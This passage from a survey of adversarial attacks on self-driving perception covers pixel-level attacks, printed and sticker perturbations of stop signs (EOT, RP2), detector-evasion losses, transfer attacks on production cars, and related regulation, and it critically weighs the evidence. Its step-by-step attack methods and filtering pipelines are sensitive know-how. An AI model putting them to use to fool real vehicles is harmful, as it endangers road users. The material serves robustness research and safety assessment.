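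DeepRoad tests a network on snowy scenes, while a worst-case attack searches for images that fool it. If a model fails on 1% of snowy scenes, DeepRoad would find about ten failures in 1,000 images, which is useful information about winter driving. An attack would instead look for a damaging change to each image, however rarely that change occurs in nature. A model that passes the snow test may therefore still fail under FGSM. Resistance to small perturbations also doesn't guarantee that a model will work in snow, which changes many pixels by large amounts.

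A model can also be consistent without being correct, since one that always steers straight ahead would pass every such test. The tests can also wrongly fail a model, because the generator might cover a lane marking or bend the edge of the road, and a different steering angle could then be right.

### Access to the pixels

All the digital attacks assume that someone can alter the image between the camera and the network. Khalid and colleagues distinguish attackers who can reach the image after the smoothing filter, between the camera and the filter, or only before the camera records it. Their unadapted attacks worked only from the first position, which they consider difficult to reach because it requires tampering with the hardware.

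Deng and colleagues imagine malware that enters the car through an online software update and intercepts each frame. Chernikova and colleagues start from a compromised control unit, one of the car's small computers. These computers share a network, the CAN bus, which does not check who sent a message, so the compromised unit could pose as the camera. Bär and colleagues point to images and other data that vehicles may one day exchange by radio. The system built by Al Islam and El-Wakeel sent frames to the server in a form that a standard network tool could recognise as JPEG images.

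An attacker with this much access may have easier options. Malware that can replace the camera image can also feed the network a picture of an empty road, and a compromised control unit may be able to send false commands directly. Deng and colleagues argue, however, that people would notice a replaced scene on the car's display but not a small perturbation. Chernikova and colleagues add that anomaly-detection software may also miss the perturbation. Stealth helps an attacker who wants to avoid discovery, but it matters less to one who needs only a few seconds of wrong steering.

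Almutairi and Barnawi attribute the high accident rate of autonomous vehicles mainly to attacks on their networks. The digital experiments do not support this claim, since researchers ran them on stored images or on a toy-sized robot. They measure how a network behaves once an attacker controls its input, but provide little evidence of how often attackers gain that control. An attacker who cannot get inside the vehicle has to change the scene in front of the camera.

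## Physical attacks on signs, roads and whole vehicles

A physical attacker can print a sign, put stickers on an existing one or paint the road without touching the vehicle's computers. However, they lose the control over exact pixel values that FGSM, DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack rely on.

### From a file to a photograph

A printer can reproduce only some colours, and even those come out slightly wrong. The camera adds noise, and the brightness changes with sun, shade and rain. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees or sky behind it, which change as the vehicle moves.

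Distance determines how many pixels the sign covers. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and records images 1,280 pixels wide, a stop sign 76 centimetres across covers about 84 pixels at 10 metres and 21 at 40 metres. A detail four pixels wide at 10 metres is one pixel wide at 40 metres. The sign also looks narrower when seen from the side.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier when photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them next to the originals on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out the images. The researchers worked in normal indoor light, held the phone roughly straight above the page, and did not adapt the attacks to printing.

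The table gives the network's accuracy for a budget of 16/255, with about 100 randomly chosen images per attack. The last column is the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered images | Photos of originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
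| Repeated FGSM steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

FGSM was the weakest attack when the image files were used directly, but the strongest when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Their tests with artificial changes to the images fit this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of those made with repeated steps.

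An attacker using FGSM at this budget could expect an estimated two thirds of the photographed images to fool the network. But the network also misclassified a fifth of the photographed originals, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate. At a budget of 2/255, the error rate was only 11 points higher for altered images than for originals.

An attacker can sometimes fool the network more often by printing only images that it already misclassifies with high confidence. For FGSM, this lowered the network's accuracy on photographs to 5.1%. For the least-likely-class attack, however, it raised accuracy to 87.5%, apparently because the high confidence depended on exact pixel values.

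Repeated steps can do much better if the attacker takes the printer and camera into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with six images and 113 photographs. Its method computes the loss from the network's output for the photographed image, but passes the gradient back as if printing and photography had changed nothing. The same substitution defeats a defence that rounds pixel values. With this method, FGSM and PGD reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, at perturbation budgets between 2/255 and 16/255. However, six images are a small sample, and a flat sheet in front of a phone is much easier to attack than a sign seen from a moving car.

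### The objection from distance and angle

A vehicle records a sign many times as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these repeated views defeat physical attacks. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with each of three attacks, using clearly visible changes (51/255 for FGSM), and printed them on office paper. They photographed the prints from two distances and ran the YOLO object detector on the photos. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

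| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated FGSM steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at half a metre, but none had any effect at one and a half metres. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong, and its one clear mistake was to label a sign as a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over the frames.

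The experiment provides weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At the longer distance, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could not reduce detection much further. Signs altered to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier also showed the opposite trend, with the attack reducing detection more from further away. With FGSM, the detector found 70% as many of these as unaltered signs at half a metre, but only 23% as many at one and a half metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the signs' coarser patterns, which remain visible from further away.

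All three attacks had optimised the perturbation for one fixed image, so there was no reason to expect it to work from other viewpoints. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this question with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of lowering the loss for one image, the attacker lowers its average over random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size and brightness, and camera noise. For a target class l, the objective is

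$$\min_{r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_t\left[J(\theta,\, t(x+r),\, l)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[d\left(t(x+r),\, t(x)\right)\right]$$

The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the transformed image close in colour to the transformed original. At each step, the attack draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and updates the image using the average gradient.

The toy classifier shows why such a perturbation has to be larger. Suppose the light multiplies both pixels by a factor s of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. The score is then s(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2.8, and the original input (0.6, 0.5) belongs to class A in all three cases. The usual perturbation of length 0.2 brings the score to zero at s = 1. In dim light (s = 0.8) the score is −0.56 and the attack works, but in bright light (s = 1.2) it is 0.56 and the attack fails. To reach the boundary in bright light, the attacker needs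 a perturbation of length 0.293, which is about 47% longer.

Athalye and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, Inception v3 assigned an altered photograph to the randomly chosen target class under 96.4% of the random transformations. They then treated rendering a three-dimensional object as another transformation and optimised the colours on the object's surface. The network classified a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and correctly in two. It classified a baseball made the same way as an espresso in 59 of 100.

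These objects show that an adversarial pattern can survive a change of viewpoint. However, they were small, and the attackers could colour the whole surface, which is rarely practical with a road sign.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the averaged objective to real signs. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), minimises

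$$\lambda\,\|M \cdot r\|_p + \text{NPS}(M \cdot r) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M \cdot r),\; l)\right]$$

The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. The function Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph. The mask M equals 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else, so the background stays unchanged.

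The choice of mask affects how well the attack works. The researchers first optimised the perturbation over the whole sign, with an L1 penalty that concentrated it on the most vulnerable places. They then used a mask to confine the perturbation to those places and optimised again with an L2 penalty. Shaping the mask like graffiti makes the stickers look like ordinary vandalism.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up the products. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0.1 and 0.9, a level of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, a level of 0.85 would score 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and a level of 0.9 would score zero.

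Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN was 91% accurate on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN was 95.7% accurate on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the network gave the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

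| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The attack works despite changes in distance and angle, but the researchers cropped the sign out of every picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the images of signs with black and white stickers more or less at random, the targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

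### Classifiers and detectors

The dispute centred on the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos published by the sticker researchers. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues give several reasons. Cropping the sign and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effects of distance and angle. The two classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so fewer pixels needed to change. A detector must also locate the sign, and it usually places its box slightly off-centre, so the pattern appears in a different position each time and the detector also processes some of the surroundings. They add that no vehicle can use a classifier that works only on neatly cropped signs.

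They did not claim that detectors were immune, and two months later members of the same group fooled Faster R-CNN. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from videos of approaches to stop signs and used many tiny FGSM steps to lower the average score that the detector gave the sign. All three of their patterns worked when inserted into video files.

Two of the patterns made little difference when printed on real signs. Faster R-CNN detected the signs carrying them in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. The third pattern, which distorted the sign much more, lowered the rate to 37%, against 74% for the ordinary sign. These comparisons understate the attacks' effect because the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to detect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign succeeded only occasionally, even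 in video files.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had more success with stickers. They added random positions, sizes and perspectives to RP₂ and changed its loss. YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so the attack has to hide the sign from all 1,805 boxes. The new loss is the highest probability of a stop sign in any of them:

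$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{cell } s,\, \text{box } b)$$

When this maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector misses the stop sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which this happened. Faster R-CNN was not used to make the poster, so the last row measures how well the attack transfers to that detector.

| Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
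| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The 2018 results show that signs designed to fool detectors do so, although the signs from 2017 did not. The objection did show that a pattern has to be strong to work on the road. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey by Yan and Yin (2025), describes the perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes and the risk to automated driving as huge. But anyone can see these stickers and posters, even if a passer-by may take them for graffiti or wear.

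The detector tests also covered distances only up to 30 feet (9 metres). A car travelling at 30 miles per hour should already be braking at that distance.

### Tests on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, attacked the speed-sign recognition of a production car whose software they could not inspect. They made altered signs for classifiers of their own and relied on transfer. Because they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, they filtered the candidates before printing any:

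1. Optimise about 1,500 speed signs with a version of EOT that draws new transformations at every step. An extra penalty keeps the changes grey, so that they resemble dirt or sun damage.
2. Show the signs on a television and photograph the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees.
3. Run a different classifier on the photographs and keep the roughly 100 signs that fool it from more than 90% of the positions at which it reads the original correctly.
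4. Choose among these by eye and print a small number at full size.

They placed the prints around a test track in the Negev desert, drove past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, and recorded the system's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap.

The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the filters, so it does not show how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. It also depends on the researchers' counting rules, which treated a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, although missing a speed limit can be dangerous too. Some signs unexpectedly froze the recognition system for about a minute, and the researchers counted these as successes. The experiment measured only which sign the system reported, not whether the car changed its speed.

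Results from one car are also weak evidence about others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system but did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected from the academic results.

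The paper identifies "spatial memorization" as a likely reason. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign until the car has passed that location. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to suppress it in practically every frame as the car approaches, because one correct detection is enough for the system to store it. The same memory helps an attacker create a false sign.

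Suppose a car records 60 usable frames during an approach, each result is independent of the others, and a single detection puts a sign into memory. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames would keep it out of memory in only 4.6% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear in 5% of frames would succeed at least once in 95.4% of approaches. Real frames are not independent, and a system may wait for several detections before accepting a sign, but the example shows why a success rate per frame is a poor guide to success over a whole approach. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* therefore proposes measures of success that include the effect of memory, and uses them to re-examine earlier attacks.

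### From a perception error to a driving error

Remembering signs is one of several ways a vehicle can recover from a detector's mistake. A tracker links detections from successive frames, predicts where each object should appear next, and keeps tracking it for a while even if the detector misses it. A map may already contain a stop sign that the detector missed. Radar or lidar can reveal a pedestrian the camera missed, though neither can read the word on a sign. The planner then uses this information to set the vehicle's speed and path.

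In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an attack's effect remains after this process. They printed full-size stop signs from three published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres. From these videos, they calculated how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance range.

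They then drove a simulated car through a model of San Francisco and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulation dropped 60% of the detections at that distance. The rest of the car's software was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and conventional controllers. They ran each combination of attack and detector ten times at each of three speeds.

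| Detector | Attack | Average success on the detector | Stop signs missed by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP₂ | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

The car stopped in time in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks had mostly worked at long range, where missing a sign does no harm. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames. The car crosses those five metres in about 0.37 seconds, which gives the tracker seven frames at 20 frames per second. The detector finds the sign in six or seven of them.

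Some of the averages in the table also make the attacks look stronger than they were. The 71.2% for YOLO v2 is the plain average over nine distance ranges, and the model cannot detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign over the same ranges is 66.4%, so the attack adds only about five percentage points.

Finding no failures in 30 runs of any one combination is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. For two of the attacks, Wang and colleagues had to recreate the signs because the original code was unavailable, although their version of RP₂ came close to its published success rate. The simulation also deletes each detection independently, whereas a real attack may hide the sign for many frames in a row, which makes it harder for a tracker to keep track of the sign.

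An attacker can also take the car into account. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had optimised for a range of sign sizes that does not match what a camera sees during an approach, and had ignored the braking distance. Their method, SysAdv, corrects both and can be added to existing attacks. It raised the rate at which the car ran the stop sign by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the rate started at zero. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) had similarly concluded that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made examples.

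Perception errors can affect driving more directly in an end-to-end model, which may have no separate tracker or planner to correct them. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) attacked such models by painting black lines on the road in a driving simulator. They searched for line positions and angles that would send the car off course, rather than computing a pattern pixel by pixel.

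The lines were highly effective on right turns and much less so on straight roads. The researchers examined the network's internal activity and found that the painted road produced patterns similar to those from entirely different training scenes. Because the model was driving, the experiment includes the feedback that studies of recorded images leave out. But it was a simulation, and a vehicle with separate lane tracking might respond differently.

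Production cars may have related weaknesses. Morgulis and colleagues describe work by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which set off a Tesla's automatic wipers by displaying noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could produce a false lane, but at the time nobody had demonstrated this in real driving.

### Billboards and generated stop signs

PhysGAN uses a generative model to produce a roadside billboard poster that changes a vehicle's predicted steering angle. A discriminator pushes the generator to make the poster resemble an ordinary advertisement. The generator learns from video of whole drives past the billboard, so one poster has to change the prediction in many frames as the billboard grows and moves across the image. Like EOT, this method averages over many views, but these are recorded rather than produced by random transformations.

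A billboard is a convenient place for an attack because advertisers change its contents often and nobody expects it to look a certain way. The researchers tested printed posters using video filmed from a passing car. Their test shows that the attack still works when the image is printed and filmed with a real camera, but not that a car controlled by the model would leave its lane.

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors without any access to their networks. They prompted a text-to-image diffusion model for stop signs without the features people rely on, such as the octagonal shape, the red colour or the word "STOP". Detectors often still reported a stop sign. In the most successful case, the detection rate was 88%, while 93% of the people in a user study did not recognise a stop sign. A Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed images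 it was shown as stop signs.

These images are unrestricted adversarial examples, and the attack needs no gradient, no queries and little expertise. The researchers attribute its success to features that diffusion models reproduce and that detectors use but people do not, which fits the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues. The attack also creates false sign detections instead of hiding real signs, so it would be more effective against a system that stores past detections. As in the earlier test on a production car, the result covers only what the car recognised. Whether the car would brake depends on its map, its other checks and the driver.

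Researchers staged all the attacks described here, in experiments published between 2016 and 2024. None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a public road. This absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a car that misses a sign may leave no record of the reason. An attacker also has simpler options, such as removing the sign or covering it with a bag, which mislead human drivers as well.

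### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to the vehicle, deal with them and test whether the measures work. The regulation does not set a minimum robust accuracy or require testing with a specific attack such as PGD. Its annex of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The text does not mention altered signs, but a manufacturer can include them in its risk assessment.

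ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends two safety standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO 21448 on systems that behave dangerously without a fault. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for an AI component, choose suitable data, and collect evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, a separate standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

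Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit of these texts. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. But under Article 2, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI systems in products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle type approval, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must take Article 15's requirements into account when it adopts new type-approval rules for AI systems that serve as safety components.
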